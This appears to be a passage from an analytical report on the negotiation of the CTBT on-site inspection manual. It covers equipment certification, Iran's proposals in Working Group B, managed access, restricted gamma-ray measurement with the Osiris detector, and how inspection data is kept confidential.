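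The delegates found no such compromise on how soon the team must leave the country. Under the Protocol, the two sides review the preliminary findings within 24 hours of the end of the inspection, and the team then leaves "as soon as possible". Iran wanted to replace this phrase with a 72-hour limit. Britain reminded the delegates that leaving Kazakhstan had taken six days, and the Americans pointed out that the inspected state would have to finish its own post-inspection work within the same 72 hours. The delegates put the paragraph in brackets.

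The experience in Kazakhstan was strong evidence against a 72-hour limit, but not against having a limit. A limit of ten days, for example, would have given the inspected state some certainty, but the cable mentions no such proposal. However, a limit based on the 2008 exercise might soon have been too short, because the team in Jordan brought three times as much equipment. An inspection team also depends on the inspected state's help to reach the border, so a strict deadline would need an exception for delays caused by that state.

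### What it means to certify an instrument

The inspected state also has to let foreigners bring in many tonnes of equipment, some of which could record things that have nothing to do with a nuclear explosion. Under the Protocol, the first Conference of the States Parties approves a list of equipment. Before an inspection, the Secretariat certifies that each instrument "has been calibrated, maintained and protected", and attaches papers and seals. The inspected state may check the equipment, papers and seals at the point of entry and turn away anything unapproved, uncertified or outside the inspection mandate. But it must get the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of arrival, unless the two sides agree on a different time. According to FAS's *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the Protocol, the state has no other right to keep approved equipment out, though it can restrict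 the equipment's use under the rules on managed access.

The delegates could not agree on what the Secretariat confirms when it certifies equipment. The Americans said it confirmed that the instrument was calibrated, maintained and protected, "and nothing more". Russia argued that certification is different from calibration. An instrument may have several functions, it said, so the text should explain which equipment serves which purpose, and the group needed common standards. The American reading is closer to the words of the Protocol, but Russia had identified a real gap, because a perfectly calibrated camera may also contain a radio transmitter. The Americans later said that certification confirms that equipment meets the requirements of the treaty, which sounds broader than their first position. Russia still accepted none of the proposed changes, and the delegates moved the question to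 the next session.

Even the word "approved" was unclear. When Iran asked what it meant, Britain said it referred to approval by the Conference. Russia noted that the text also had to deal with equipment listed in the mandate for a particular inspection and equipment that the inspected state had accepted.

Iran wanted the inspected state to check every item at the point of entry, and China worried about how long that would take. Russia went further and insisted that the inspected state should have the source code, the human-readable text of the programs, for all software. The Secretariat suggested using a checksum instead, a short code that is calculated from a file and will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. States would examine the equipment in advance, during what the delegates called familiarisation, and the Secretariat would record the software's checksum. At the point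 of entry, the inspected state could recalculate the checksum and compare the two.

A checksum takes minutes, while nobody could review the source code of a whole inspection's software in 36 hours. But a matching checksum shows only that the program is the one states saw earlier, not that it is harmless. Source code would help a state look for hidden functions, although the state would also need proof that the program on the instrument was built from that code. The best solution would probably be to examine the software thoroughly long before any inspection and check it with a checksum at the border. However, manufacturers of commercial equipment might refuse to hand over their code, and the cable does not record how Russia responded to the Secretariat's idea.

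### The equipment list after 2009

During the same session, Russia remarked that the group would at some point have to "have a real discussion about real equipment". The workshop in Baden attempted this. Six groups of experts filled in tables for the techniques of the first 25 days, using a format borrowed from the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The previous specifications came largely from a workshop in June 2000. Many were outdated, and those for radioactive gases were mostly obsolete. The Protocol gives the inspected state rights over "photographic originals", but digital cameras had replaced film, so the experts had to agree that the term now meant the removable memory card.

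The experts had the same trouble deciding how specific to be. According to Sweeney, the seismic group wanted the equipment list to be general enough that states would not have to reapprove an instrument after a minor software update, but specific enough to match the equipment named in an inspection mandate. They changed "shovel" to "digging tool" because the right tool depends on the seismometer and the ground. The camera group agreed on everything except whether inspectors could have lenses outside the range of 24 to 85 millimetres, which would let them photograph distant objects. The group also specified that it must be possible to switch off any transmitter built into the larger camera, which deals with one version of Russia's worry.

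The seismic group wants to avoid new approvals after minor updates, which is hard to reconcile with the Secretariat's checksum because even a harmless update changes the code and therefore the checksum. States would have to examine the new version, trust the Secretariat's description of it, or make inspectors use the old one.

The groups in Baden made little progress on certification. Many left that column of the table empty because they thought it irrelevant to their equipment or too early to discuss. The camera group suggested moving certification out of the list and into the Secretariat's own documents. This would have shortened the list, but it would also have removed the disputed subject from the document that the Conference is to approve.

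By the autumn of 2012, the Secretariat had written a six-stage certification procedure that completed the technical work in advance, leaving only paperwork and a signature for when an inspection was called. Sweeney, reporting from that year's workshop, writes that Working Group B had approved a template for the equipment list, but states had yet to accept the certification procedure. Workshop participants wanted to certify whole systems instead of single items and warned that too much paperwork would slow everyone down at the border.

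### The case for detail and the case for discretion

The case for detailed procedures was stronger than the Americans allowed. The inspected state does not choose the inspectors, and once they are in the country it needs 26 votes in the Council to stop them after their progress report. Written procedures are one of the few limits it can hold them to. They help the state prepare, because it knows roughly how many places the inspectors will visit and what equipment they will bring. They also make it harder for a team leader to be strict with a weak state and lenient with a powerful one. Written procedures help the state that requested the inspection too. If the team detects no aftershocks, the Council needs to know whether the monitoring was good enough for that result to be meaningful, and a minimum standard would give it a basis for deciding.

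The argument for relying on inspectors' expertise was also weak in 2009. According to the same cable, there were plans to train 50 more stand-in inspectors, but almost none of the nominees had experience with nuclear matters or on-site inspections. Inspectors with so little experience need more written guidance than veterans do.

The best argument for discretion is that the people drafting the manual in Vienna cannot know the site in advance. The rock may be hard or soft, and the team may be working in a desert or next to a railway. The team has only a few weeks while the evidence fades, and each result should change where it looks next. Exact numbers in the manual also give a guilty state grounds to challenge the inspection. If the manual sets a limit of 5 kilometres and one pair of stations stands 5.3 kilometres apart, that state can claim that the whole search was invalid. Coxhead, who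 played the inspected state's chief representative in the September 2012 rehearsal, concluded that the manual could offer some guidance when the state's secrets clashed with the inspectors' immunities, but that it was critical for the two sides to have room to negotiate.

I find neither case convincing for every subject, and the delegates didn't apply either of them consistently.

The group also disagreed over how specifically the manual should describe the help an inspected state should give. The United States wanted it to list specific things the state should do, while China and Iran insisted on broad wording. Iran wanted precise rules for the inspectors but flexibility for the inspected state, and the United States wanted roughly the reverse. Slovakia complained that the text on preparing a base for the inspectors was so vague that it could mean pointing to a field or constructing a building.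 Russia found even the word "guidance" too strong and preferred "recommendations". Coxhead promised to change the section's tone by referring to negotiation and avoiding directives.

On technical subjects, the manual could meet both concerns by fixing the required result, such as detecting tremors down to a certain magnitude in the part of the area being searched, and letting the team leader choose the sensor layout and record the reasons for it. The inspected state and the Council could then check the work against a standard, and the inspectors could still adapt the layout to local conditions such as a nearby railway.

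### What the exercise in Kazakhstan could settle

Evidence from 2008 was most useful where delegates disagreed about a fact. It showed that inspectors could analyse seismic data in less than ten days and that a large team might need more than three days to leave. Both findings came from a single exercise at a former test site that the Secretariat knew well, so neither gives a reliable figure for a jungle or a mountain range. The spacing of stations is also a factual question, but answering it requires tests in different kinds of rock and a threshold that states have agreed beforehand.

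The exercise could not show whether inspectors should need consent to mark a boundary, whether a state should see the inspectors' source code, or how far to trust a team leader. The answers depend on how much the inspected state fears spying and how much other states fear obstruction. An exercise is a poor test of either fear, because the people playing the inspected state have no illegal explosion to hide and those playing the inspectors have little reason to spy.

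## Attempts to settle treaty questions through the manual

Some proposals at the CTBTO session of August 2009 were about states' rights rather than matters that clearly belong in a technical manual, such as the spacing of seismic stations. They concerned whose evidence counts, who can stop an inspection, and whether a state must follow rules it has not accepted. Iran raised most of them while the group was discussing its paper on points missing from the model text. Several would have changed, through the manual, terms that negotiators had settled in the 1996 treaty. The United States also made proposals that other delegations thought went beyond the treaty.

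### Whose evidence counts

When an inspection request relies on information from national technical means, Article IV requires that the information be "relevant" and that the state obtained it in line with generally recognized principles of international law. The treaty names nobody to check these two conditions, and the Director-General checks only that the request is complete.

Iran wanted the Executive Council to consider certain evidence only if its members agreed by consensus that it was relevant and properly obtained. The Americans replied that each state judges these questions for itself, and that the proposal was outside the treaty and had no place in the manual. The cable describing the exchange does not record a decision or mention any brackets marking the text as disputed.

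An inspection needs 30 of the Council's 51 votes, so a member that distrusts a satellite image now has to find 21 others who will not vote in favour to block the request. Under Iran's proposal, that member could have excluded the image on its own, and a request based only on national technical means would have failed on a single objection.

Iran had already lost this argument. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, argues that verification should be "solely based on the data collected from the international monitoring system". He presented a complete compromise text for the treaty at that meeting, and the UN's library lists Iran's *Draft comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty* (1996). According to FAS, all delegations eventually accepted the wording that permits national technical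 means. The 2009 proposal would have reversed much of Iran's concession.

But Iran was not alone in its distrust. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) points out that a state may be unwilling to share evidence that reveals how its sensors work, and that other states may not understand or trust the evidence if it does. China's declaration on the treaty, in the UN Treaty Collection's *Traité d'interdiction complète des essais nucléaires*, supports verification but firmly opposes any abuse of it that infringes China's sovereignty, including through espionage or human intelligence. China's concern is close to Iran's, but it does not justify letting one Council member exclude evidence. The manual could instead have required the requesting state to describe on a standard form how and when it collected the data, so that each member could decide how much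 to believe.

### Stopping an abusive inspection

Iran also proposed a direct way for an inspected state to stop an inspection it considered frivolous or abusive. The inspected state could complain to the Director-General, and could also have the Council punish the state that had requested the inspection.

Britain called this "revolutionary" because it bypassed the Council's power to end an inspection. The Americans said that the draft already covered how inspections end and how the Council handles abuse, and Germany said it would never support the text. Iran answered that the manual relates to all parts of the treaty and could therefore deal with the matter. By that reasoning, the manual could be used to change almost anything in the treaty. The cable does not mention brackets here either.

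Iran had nevertheless found a weakness in the treaty. The treaty expressly allows the Council to stop an inspection against the team's wishes only after the team sends its progress report, which may be as late as the 25th day. Article II requires the Council to consider any complaint about abuse of treaty rights, but it sets no deadline and does not mention suspending an inspection. An innocent state might therefore host a malicious inspection for about three weeks before the Council voted on whether to stop it.

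The Director-General is the wrong person to close this gap, because he or she is responsible for the inspection team and would have to rule on a political accusation between two states. A guilty state would also have a strong reason to complain on the first day, since the evidence fades while the inspectors wait. In 1996 Velayati wanted the Council to have the power to halt frivolous or abusive inspections, so Iran was now asking for more than it had during the treaty talks. A rule that the Council must meet within 72 hours of a complaint, while the inspectors keep working, would have protected an innocent state nearly as well. That rule belongs in the Council's rules of procedure, which the Conference of the States Parties has to approve.

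### How many people may drill

The limit of 40 inspectors in the country does not apply during drilling. The Protocol requires the team to be no larger than necessary and leaves its size to the Director-General. Iran wanted the team leader and the inspected state to agree on how many people could be in the country and in the inspection area during drilling.

Coxhead replied that the treaty deliberately sets no number because so much about drilling is unknown in advance. The inspected state would learn of the extra staff from a revised inspection mandate and from the notice of their arrival. Iran asked for time to consult other delegations, and the cable contains nothing further on the matter.

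If the inspected state had to agree to the number of drilling staff, it could block drilling by refusing every number proposed, even after 26 Council members had voted to drill. But the state has to house, feed and transport the staff and is reimbursed only later, so it could reasonably ask for an estimate. Nobody in 2009 had much basis for one, because the Secretariat had not drilled in Kazakhstan. Britain suggested drilling as a subject for future workshops.

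Clear treaty wording settled one of these disputes. Iran proposed that inspectors who left the country during an inspection should not be allowed to return. The Americans pointed out that the treaty entitles inspectors to multiple-entry visas, and Iran withdrew the proposal. Iran also wanted the requesting state to be held responsible for any secrets its observer revealed after the inspection. The model text already had a paragraph on this, and Coxhead doubted whether either that paragraph or Iran's version was legal.

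### Duties of the inspected state

The treaty obliges the inspected state to make "every reasonable effort" to demonstrate its compliance and to assist the team throughout, while the Protocol obliges the inspectors to inconvenience the state as little as possible. The delegates had to turn these general duties into practical ones, and the draft listed eight steps that the inspected state should take, some obligatory and some voluntary. Russia and Britain wanted to list the two kinds separately. This was sensible because the inspection report must describe how far the state cooperated, and a state that declines a voluntary step should not appear to have broken a rule.

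The Americans proposed adding that the inspected state should limit its activities in or near the inspection area so that they do not disturb the inspectors' measurements. Iran objected that this reversed the Protocol, which requires inspectors to avoid disturbing the state. The Americans cited the state's duty to make every reasonable effort.

The Americans had a good technical reason, because blasting in a quarry could drown out the weak aftershocks that inspectors are trying to detect. But the word "near" would extend the duty beyond the inspection area, while the treaty's access obligations apply only within it. A mine a few kilometres outside the boundary might have to stop work for weeks. The Protocol provides for reimbursing the state for expenses related to the team's stay and activities, but these may not include a mine's lost production. The group kept the American text but moved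 it from the list to a separate paragraph.

The Americans also wanted the state to help the team and its equipment get in and out of the inspection area, not just the country. Iran feared that it would have to move equipment around its territory continuously. According to the American account, Russia worried about how states would reconcile the changes with their domestic laws and thought the text might contradict the treaty and the Protocol. The discussion then drifted to access to individual sites inside the area, and the delegates left text in brackets.

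Even allies of the United States were uneasy about putting its list of the inspected state's duties in the manual's chapter on general provisions. Britain supported the list but wanted it in the chapter on logistics, and thought the manual should not tell the inspected state what to do. Germany also wanted to move the list.

### Changing the manual after entry into force

The Americans proposed text on how to change the manual once the treaty is in force, and at first the delegates agreed easily. They divided changes into "substantive" (technical) and "administrative" (editorial) ones, and the Council would decide which kind a change was. They also accepted an American proposal to notify inspectors quickly of changes that affect safety.

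These definitions do not match the treaty, which groups "administrative or technical" matters together as those that states can change by a simplified procedure. In the manual, technical changes were now the more serious kind. This made little difference until Iran proposed treating the two kinds differently.

Iran proposed that substantive changes take effect for a state only if that state affirmed them within a set period after the Council's decision. The Americans objected that inspectors might then have to follow different procedures in different countries. The delegates added Iran's requirement in brackets and postponed the question.

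Suppose the requirement were in force. The first version of the manual puts seismic stations 6 kilometres apart, and the Council approves a second version that puts them 5 kilometres apart. State A affirms the change. State B intends to affirm it, but its foreign ministry never sends the letter. State C refuses.

| State | Response | Version that applies | Stations for 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
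| A | Affirms | Second | 40 |
| B | Does not reply | First | 28 |
| C | Refuses | First | 28 |

If an explosion took place as far as possible from the nearest stations, inspectors in B or C would miss about a sixth of the aftershocks they could have detected in A. The Council would therefore have less reason to be reassured if inspectors found nothing in C than if they found nothing in A. Yet C could request an inspection of A under the stricter rules. This is hard to reconcile with Article IV, which gives all parties "the equal right of verification" and an equal obligation to accept it.

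C gains by refusing, because it avoids 12 stations on its territory and gives up none of its rights against A. A could have reasoned the same way. If most governments did, the new version would apply only to the few that most wanted it, which are probably not the ones that most need inspecting.

The Protocol also allows for an inspection area that crosses a border. Suppose 600 square kilometres of it are in state A and 400 in state C. The team would need 24 stations on A's side and 11 on C's, and would have to change the grid at the border. A state planning a secret test would know which side inspectors were less likely to detect it on.

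The number of possible manuals would also double with every further change, because each state could accept or refuse each change separately. Five changes could produce 32 different manuals, and inspectors would have to learn the right one in the few days before they left. States could also refuse safety improvements. A safer way of handling radioactive samples is a technical change and therefore a substantive one, so inspectors would hear about it quickly but might not be allowed to use it in C.

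The Americans were right, since Article II of the treaty requires only the Council's approval to change the manual. An amendment to the treaty itself eventually binds every party, including those that abstained, so Iran's text would have made a change to the manual easier to escape than a change to the treaty.

Iran's proposal responded to a real problem. Fewer than a third of the states that have signed the treaty sit on the Council, and the treaty does not require the Secretariat to consult the others before a change.

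A better remedy is for the Conference to use its power under the treaty to issue guidelines that the Council must follow. The Conference could require the Secretariat to send every technical change to all parties 90 days before the Council votes, and prevent any change from taking effect during an inspection. States outside the Council could then object in time to influence the vote, and all parties would still use the same manual.

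### Who may write the text

Britain's suggestion that workshops draft text raised the question of who could write the manual. Germany opposed drafting in workshops or through the Expert Communication System, which experts use to exchange papers online. Iran was willing to let workshops discuss technical questions but not write text. Unlike Germany, it supported using the online system to advance the draft between sessions.

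The Americans tried to get round the objections by distinguishing workshops a single state had organised from those Working Group B had organised. The workshop on the exercise in Kazakhstan was one of the group's own, so the Americans thought the group could adopt the recommendations made there. Italy agreed, but Shchukin, the other task leader, had to acknowledge there was no consensus to endorse them.

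Iran and Brazil had a reasonable case for refusing to give workshops a "rubber stamp". The workshop that Sweeney reported on in 2012 drew participants from only 19 states. If workshops wrote the text and the full group merely approved it, most signatories would first see it when it was nearly finished. But states don't always participate equally in full sessions either. In August 2009 Argentina's experts were not due until the second week, and China's had trouble getting visas. Coxhead promised that both could comment later, though not reopen everything.

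By 2021 Iran had become more cautious about the online system. Ghaebi (2021), in *Statement of Iran before The Plenary Meeting of the 56th Session*, asked that the group's report not mention any discussion held there. He also wanted to postpone substantive questions until experts could attend in person, because virtual meetings did not allow enough interaction between delegations. This was during the pandemic, and he presented his requests as a response to an exceptional situation. But they meant that the official record would omit whatever experts had worked out online, and delegates would probably have to argue about it again.

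### Was Iran obstructing?

The main evidence for obstruction is the set of remedies Iran proposed. They would have let one Council member exclude satellite evidence, and let the inspected state reject any proposed number of drilling staff or any technical change to the manual. Each rule would have let a single state override a majority to limit inspection.

Iran, one of the nine states whose ratification is missing, has also given a reason for not wanting the verification system to get too far ahead of the treaty. *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, says the Secretariat must not act as if the treaty were already being implemented, because this "could reduce incentives for certain nuclear-weapon states to proceed with the ratification". A government that believes this has little reason to finish the manual quickly. However, the statement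 does not mention the manual, and preparing it is part of the Preparatory Commission's mandate, which Iran says it wants the Commission to follow strictly.

An inspected state, however, has good reason to want safeguards. Foreigners with sensitive instruments will search up to 1,000 square kilometres of its territory, perhaps at the request of an enemy. Iran has some reason to fear attack. In *Iran Statement at 67th Working Group B of the CTBTO* (2026), its mission to the UN in Vienna condemns American and Israeli attacks on the country in 2025 and 2026. These attacks cannot explain proposals made in 2009, but they are unlikely to make Iran more willing to drop those proposals.

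Iran has not always tried to make inspections harder. In 1996 Velayati proposed a quick first visit, limited to visual observation, that would go ahead unless the Council stopped it. This visit would have been easier to get than an inspection under the final treaty, which needs 30 votes, although he wanted a two-thirds majority for the intrusive phase that followed. In 2009 Iran dropped its proposal on re-entry when the Americans cited the treaty, and the delegates were able to agree on consultation about boundary markers.

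Iran's later statements contain many practical requests. In *Statement by Mr. Mohammad Reza Ghaebi Deputy Permanent Representative Islamic Republic of Iran*, Ghaebi (2019) asked the Secretariat to follow up problems that a workshop had raised about the draft manual, and wanted exercises to prepare for worst-case scenarios. In 2021 he called for enough money for those exercises and for a repository of technical results open to all signatories. In August 2026 Iran welcomed the exercise in Namibia.

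Iran's insistence on consensus can protect a weak state, but it can also delay a decision. In *Statement At the 51st Session of the Preparatory Commission of CTBTO*, Gharib Abadi (2018) wanted consensus to prevail in all decision-making and warned that changing how the Commission handles its subsidiary bodies' reports could reopen agreed language. Two years later, in *Statement by Ambassador Gharibabadi before 55th Session of the Preparatory Commission*, the same ambassador (Gharibabadi, 2020) complained that the "wall of consensus" was cracking. He also opposed any further development of mobile systems for measuring radioactive gases until states agreed on their use, a condition that would let any disagreement stop the work.

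The charge of obstruction therefore applies more to Iran's remedies than to its concerns. Iran was right that the treaty leaves gaps on lawful evidence, abusive inspections and the say of states outside the Council. A reporting form, a prompt Council meeting and advance notice of changes would have done much to fill those gaps, but the American cable records no Iranian proposal of that kind, though it may have left some out. It also records no American offer of such a compromise on any of the three issues.

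## Disputes over access, radiation measurements and secret data

The techniques inspectors use to look for a nuclear explosion can also reveal unrelated secrets. Techniques that find a cavity left by a bomb would also find an underground command post, and a detector that identifies fission products in soil can also identify plutonium from a nearby weapons plant. A government planning a secret test would probably choose land its military already controls, so inspectors are likely to work near military sites, where even innocent states have secrets. The negotiators had to let states protect those secrets without helping any of them hide a test.

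### What the inspected state may close

In the CTBTO's text of the treaty, the Protocol's paragraphs on managed access list what an inspected state may do. It may cover displays, stores and equipment, control entry to buildings, and declare restricted-access sites. It may also limit radiation measurements to the presence or absence of the types and energies of radiation that matter for the inspection, and limit sampling in the same way. The list only gives examples, so a state can use other measures.

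Inspectors can't enter buildings until the inspection reaches its continuation period. The one exception is a building over the entrance to a mine or large cavern, which they may only pass through. Later, the team leader can ask to enter a particular building, but must convince the state that the inspectors can't do the work from outside. The state may still refuse "in exceptional cases and with reasonable justification".

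A restricted-access site may cover at most 4 square kilometres, and all such sites together may cover at most 50 square kilometres, or 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. The state has to reveal a site only when the inspectors ask to enter a place that includes part of it. According to the American commentary on the Protocol hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a state might therefore never have to say where its restricted sites are.

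Inspectors may put instruments right up to the boundary of a restricted site and look at the open ground inside, which helps more with some techniques than others. No point in a site of 4 square kilometres is more than about 1.1 kilometres from the boundary, so seismic stations along it would be closer to an explosion inside than many stations on an ordinary grid would be. Radiation detectors have a much shorter range. Caffrey, Alston and colleagues (2018), in *On-Site Inspection RadioIsotopic Spectroscopy (Osiris) System-Integration and Field-Testing Report*, calculated what a detector one metre above the ground would pick up if radioactive caesium-137 covered the ground evenly. About 90 percent of the signal would come from within 68 metres and 99 percent from within 214. In a square site 2 kilometres across, about 60 percent of the ground is more than 214 metres from the boundary. A state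 could therefore hide contaminated soil in a restricted site fairly easily, but would find it hard to hide aftershocks there.

In return for these rights, the state must make every reasonable effort to give the inspectors what they need by other means. A disagreement over one part of the inspection must not delay the rest. If the team credibly shows that it has to enter a restricted site, the state must admit some inspectors for specific tasks. *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013) adds that a state may not use managed access to conceal a violation.

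But the state also makes the final decision on any access, so in practice it judges whether the team has made its case. The inspectors can't overrule a refusal and can only record it in their report for the Executive Council to consider. Long negotiations also help a guilty state, because radioactive gases are among the evidence that disappears fastest.

In August 2009 the delegates drafting the manual had not agreed which chapter should cover managed access. Coxhead wanted it in the chapter on general provisions. Others questioned whether the wording was consistent.

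### How inspectors look for radioactive traces

An underground nuclear explosion can leave solid traces at the surface as well as gases such as xenon and argon-37. If material breaks through the ground, which is called venting, fission products such as caesium and zirconium may settle on the soil.

Inspectors first narrow down the area, using seismic data, visual observation and radiation surveys from vehicles or on foot. They then place a high-resolution gamma detector on a tripod at promising spots. According to *In situ Gamma Spectroscopy* (2014), a draft field procedure, they use this measurement to shrink the search area further and to identify relevant isotopes. The inspectors also collect soil and gas samples, and analyse them on site if they can. They may send samples abroad only if they show they can't do the necessary analysis on site. At least two laboratories must then analyse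 them, and the inspected state may keep part of each sample.

The gases cause little trouble over secrecy. Inspectors have to separate xenon from everything else before they measure it, which probably removes anything secret, according to *Initial recommendations for restricting gamma-ray spectrometry measurements of radionuclides for on-site inspections*, an early paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. Inspectors can't measure argon-37 by gamma spectrometry. Solids cause the difficulty because inspectors measure them without separating them first.

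Solid traces also decay, but at very different rates. The table shows how much of each of six isotopes would remain, based on half-lives given by Caffrey and colleagues.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 30 days | Left after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molybdenum-99 | 2.7 days | 0.05% | Practically none |
| Iodine-131 | 8 days | 7% | Practically none |
| Barium-140 | 12.8 days | 20% | Practically none |
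| Zirconium-95 | 64 days | 72% | 2% |
| Cerium-144 | 285 days | 93% | 41% |
| Caesium-137 | 30 years | Nearly 100% | 98% |

Caesium-137 lasts longest, but on its own it is weak evidence of a recent event because old tests and reactor accidents have also left it in soil. Inspectors can compare it with caesium-134, which reactors produce and nuclear explosions essentially do not. After the Fukushima accident, the two were about equally radioactive. Measuring caesium-134 can therefore help to clear an innocent state.

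### What a full spectrum gives away

A gamma spectrometer measures the energies of gamma rays and plots how many arrive at each energy. The graph may have more than 100 peaks. Each isotope produces peaks at its own energies, and the size of a peak shows how much of the isotope is there. The detector records every isotope in range, including those unrelated to a nuclear test.

Caffrey and colleagues present a gamma spectrum from uranium that had been in a reactor. Along with the peaks from fission products, it has one at 1,001 kiloelectronvolts (keV) that reveals the uranium-238 itself. Specialists can also use gamma spectra to work out the enrichment of uranium or the grade of plutonium, which weapons programmes guard closely. Some gamma rays travel 200 metres or more, so an inspector outside a fence could record rays from inside it.

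Working Group B agreed to restrict gamma measurements to 17 isotopes, listed in a January 2012 paper. The earlier American proposal discussed in the Livermore paper had included only seven of these, so the final list lets inspectors measure more. States agreed on it while much of the manual was still in dispute, probably because they could discuss each isotope on physical grounds, namely whether an explosion produces it and what else it might reveal.

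The Livermore paper describes two ways to apply such a list. The instrument can record the whole spectrum and report only part of it, or it can record only part. Overlapping peaks are a problem for the second method, though it sounds safer. Iodine-132, which is on the list, has a peak at 667.7 keV, and antimony-125, which is not, has one at 671.1 keV. To measure the iodine correctly, the software must also measure the antimony and withhold that result.

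An American radiation detector called Osiris uses software that comes from a device for identifying the contents of chemical munitions. The operator sees a bar for each of 17 isotopes, with more detail on request, but never the spectrum. Three natural isotopes also appear, to show that the detector is working. The computer encrypts the full spectrum before saving it, and the decryption key stays on another computer that is not taken into the field.

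The designers also had to secure the detector's memory. The standard model keeps its latest spectrum even when switched off, so anyone could copy the spectrum by plugging the detector into a different computer. The manufacturer altered Osiris's detectors so that they erase the spectrum when the operator disconnects the cable.

### Testing the restricted measurement

If the spectrum is hidden, an expert cannot check it for software mistakes. An error of 0.9 percent in the energy scale would make caesium-137 look like iodine-132. *Osiris Validation & Verification Report* (Caffrey, Krebs and Wharton, 2019) describes an automatic calibration that took 100 seconds and was accurate to 0.012 percent. In month-long outdoor tests in winter and summer, the energy scale drifted by no more than 0.113 keV, far less than the 6 keV between the caesium-137 and iodine-132 peaks.

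Testing whether Osiris would recognise an explosion was harder. The developers knew of no high-resolution spectra from real nuclear tests, because germanium detectors did not exist when most countries stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963. Two other American laboratories therefore produced 100 artificial spectra. Warren and Milbrath (2017) explain in *Scenarios and Spectra Set for CTBT OSI Measurement* that they used real spectra where possible but often had to add computer simulations.

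The 2018 report groups the spectra into eight scenarios. Four involve illegal explosions, including one that released only gas and one whose weak traces inspectors measured a year later. The other four involve innocent sources of radioactivity: an old test site, accidents like those at Fukushima and Chernobyl, and waste from reprocessing nuclear fuel. An experienced specialist analysed each spectrum by eye, using interactive software, and Osiris analysed it automatically. Osiris detected 98.1 percent of the relevant isotopes that were present and wrongly reported 3.8 percent of the absent ones as present.

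The first figure is reassuring because an explosion usually leaves several isotopes, so inspectors can miss one and still find evidence of it. The second is less reassuring because, if the errors were independent and equally likely for all 17 isotopes, nearly half of all measurements at a clean site would falsely show at least one isotope. Inspectors would have to repeat measurements and look for isotopes that belong together, such as zirconium-95 and the niobium-95 it decays into. The test also scored individual isotopes, so it does not measure how often a team would reach the right conclusion about an event.

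In March 2017 the developers took two instruments to the former test site in Nevada, where old explosions have left the ground radioactive. Background radiation was 15 times as high at one location as at the other. They put a small source of six-month-old fission products one metre below each detector, and Osiris found zirconium-95 and niobium-95 both times. This shows that old contamination does not always hide new traces, although a source directly under the detector is easier to find than thin fallout spread over a hillside.

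All the laboratories involved were American, and the US Department of Energy paid for the work. A state that suspects the United States of spying might want to repeat the tests itself and see the source code, which Russia demanded for all inspection software in 2009.

States can disagree about what even a well-tested instrument should display. The Protocol lets the inspected state restrict measurements to "presence or absence", which, read strictly, means a yes or no for each isotope. Osiris also displays amounts. Inspectors can use these to estimate when the fission took place, because short-lived isotopes disappear first, and compare that with the date of the suspicious event. A state could reasonably object that amounts reveal more than the Protocol requires it to show. Engineers can build either version, but the states have to decide which one to accept.

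### Three levels of secrecy

Inspectors also bring back photographs, maps, seismic records and notes, which the radiation list does not cover. Chapter 10 of the draft manual was meant to cover who could see this material. According to the leaked American cable on the CTBTO session of August 2009, the chapter had three levels of confidentiality and a "need to know" rule that would let inspectors see protected data only if their own work required it.

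The Americans objected to the rule because they thought it would keep information from the people who needed it, and they feared that someone could abuse the levels. Both objections are plausible. If the seismic group can't see a raised xenon reading, it may put its stations in the wrong valley. A guilty state might also demand the highest level for whatever looked most incriminating.

The case for the chapter was better than the American account suggests, because what the inspectors learn may reach the state that requested the inspection. That state can send an observer if the inspected state agrees. The team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may contact his or her embassy throughout the inspection. Without some limit, the observer could describe a photograph to a hostile government on the day it was taken. The inspected state could refuse the observer, but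 that would look suspicious.

A compromise might have been to apply the lowest level of protection within the team to results for the 17 isotopes and anything else inspectors need to plan the search. The state could still have asked for stricter protection against people outside the team. The cable reports no agreement on changing the chapter.

The inspection report raised the same problem on a larger scale, because it goes to every party to the treaty. Iran argued that the group couldn't guarantee to keep highly protected information out of the attachments. Germany, which opposed Iran on many other points, agreed and wanted such information handled separately. Coxhead suggested that a small group work on the problem, and China supported him.

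### Secrets that nobody recognises in time

The three levels work only if somebody knows which level each piece of data belongs to. The Secretariat was developing a computer system for use in the field to receive data, classify them and send them to the right place. In 2009 Coxhead discussed it with experts, mainly from the five states the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The Russians did not believe the classification step would work.

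The Americans pointed out that some data have to be processed before anyone can tell whether they are sensitive. For example, a raw radar recording of the ground may not reveal a tunnel until software turns it into an image. The Secretariat's aftershock system already processed its data separately, and the experts expected separate processing to be common for the techniques used in the continuation period.

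Inspectors might also record secret data without noticing, treat them as ordinary and share them within the team before the inspected state recognised them as classified. The experts worked through several scenarios and found that secret data could get into the general system unless someone screened them first.

A British expert thought the problem was small, and a British paper for an earlier workshop had concluded that only a few percent of inspection data would belong at the higher levels. If so, the state would have little to check, and most of the team's work could go ahead without delay. But the figure measures only the volume of data, and a few files could still do great damage. Three percent of 10,000 files is 300, and one photograph among them could do more damage than the other 299 together. The American and British experts agreed to prepare more scenarios.

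The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives the inspected state some protection by letting it examine all photographs, measurements and samples, and keep photographs of sensitive sites that are unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors must return any irrelevant material, although they can't return what they have learned from it. The experts in 2009 were worried about the harder case of data that are secret but also relevant to the inspection, which the duty to return material does not cover.

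### Why experts cannot settle it

The isotope list works because most of what a state wants to hide in a gamma spectrum has no bearing on whether a bomb went off. Software can separate the secret data from the evidence of an explosion, and specialists from any country can test how well it does so. No filter can do the same for a photograph of a tunnel entrance, which may show a missile store, a test shaft or both.

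Outside experts can't check a state's claim that data is secret. Only the inspected state knows what its secrets are, and it can't prove that something is secret without revealing at least part of it. Experts can judge whether the data might help to explain the suspicious event, but not whether the state is protecting a real secret or hiding a test.

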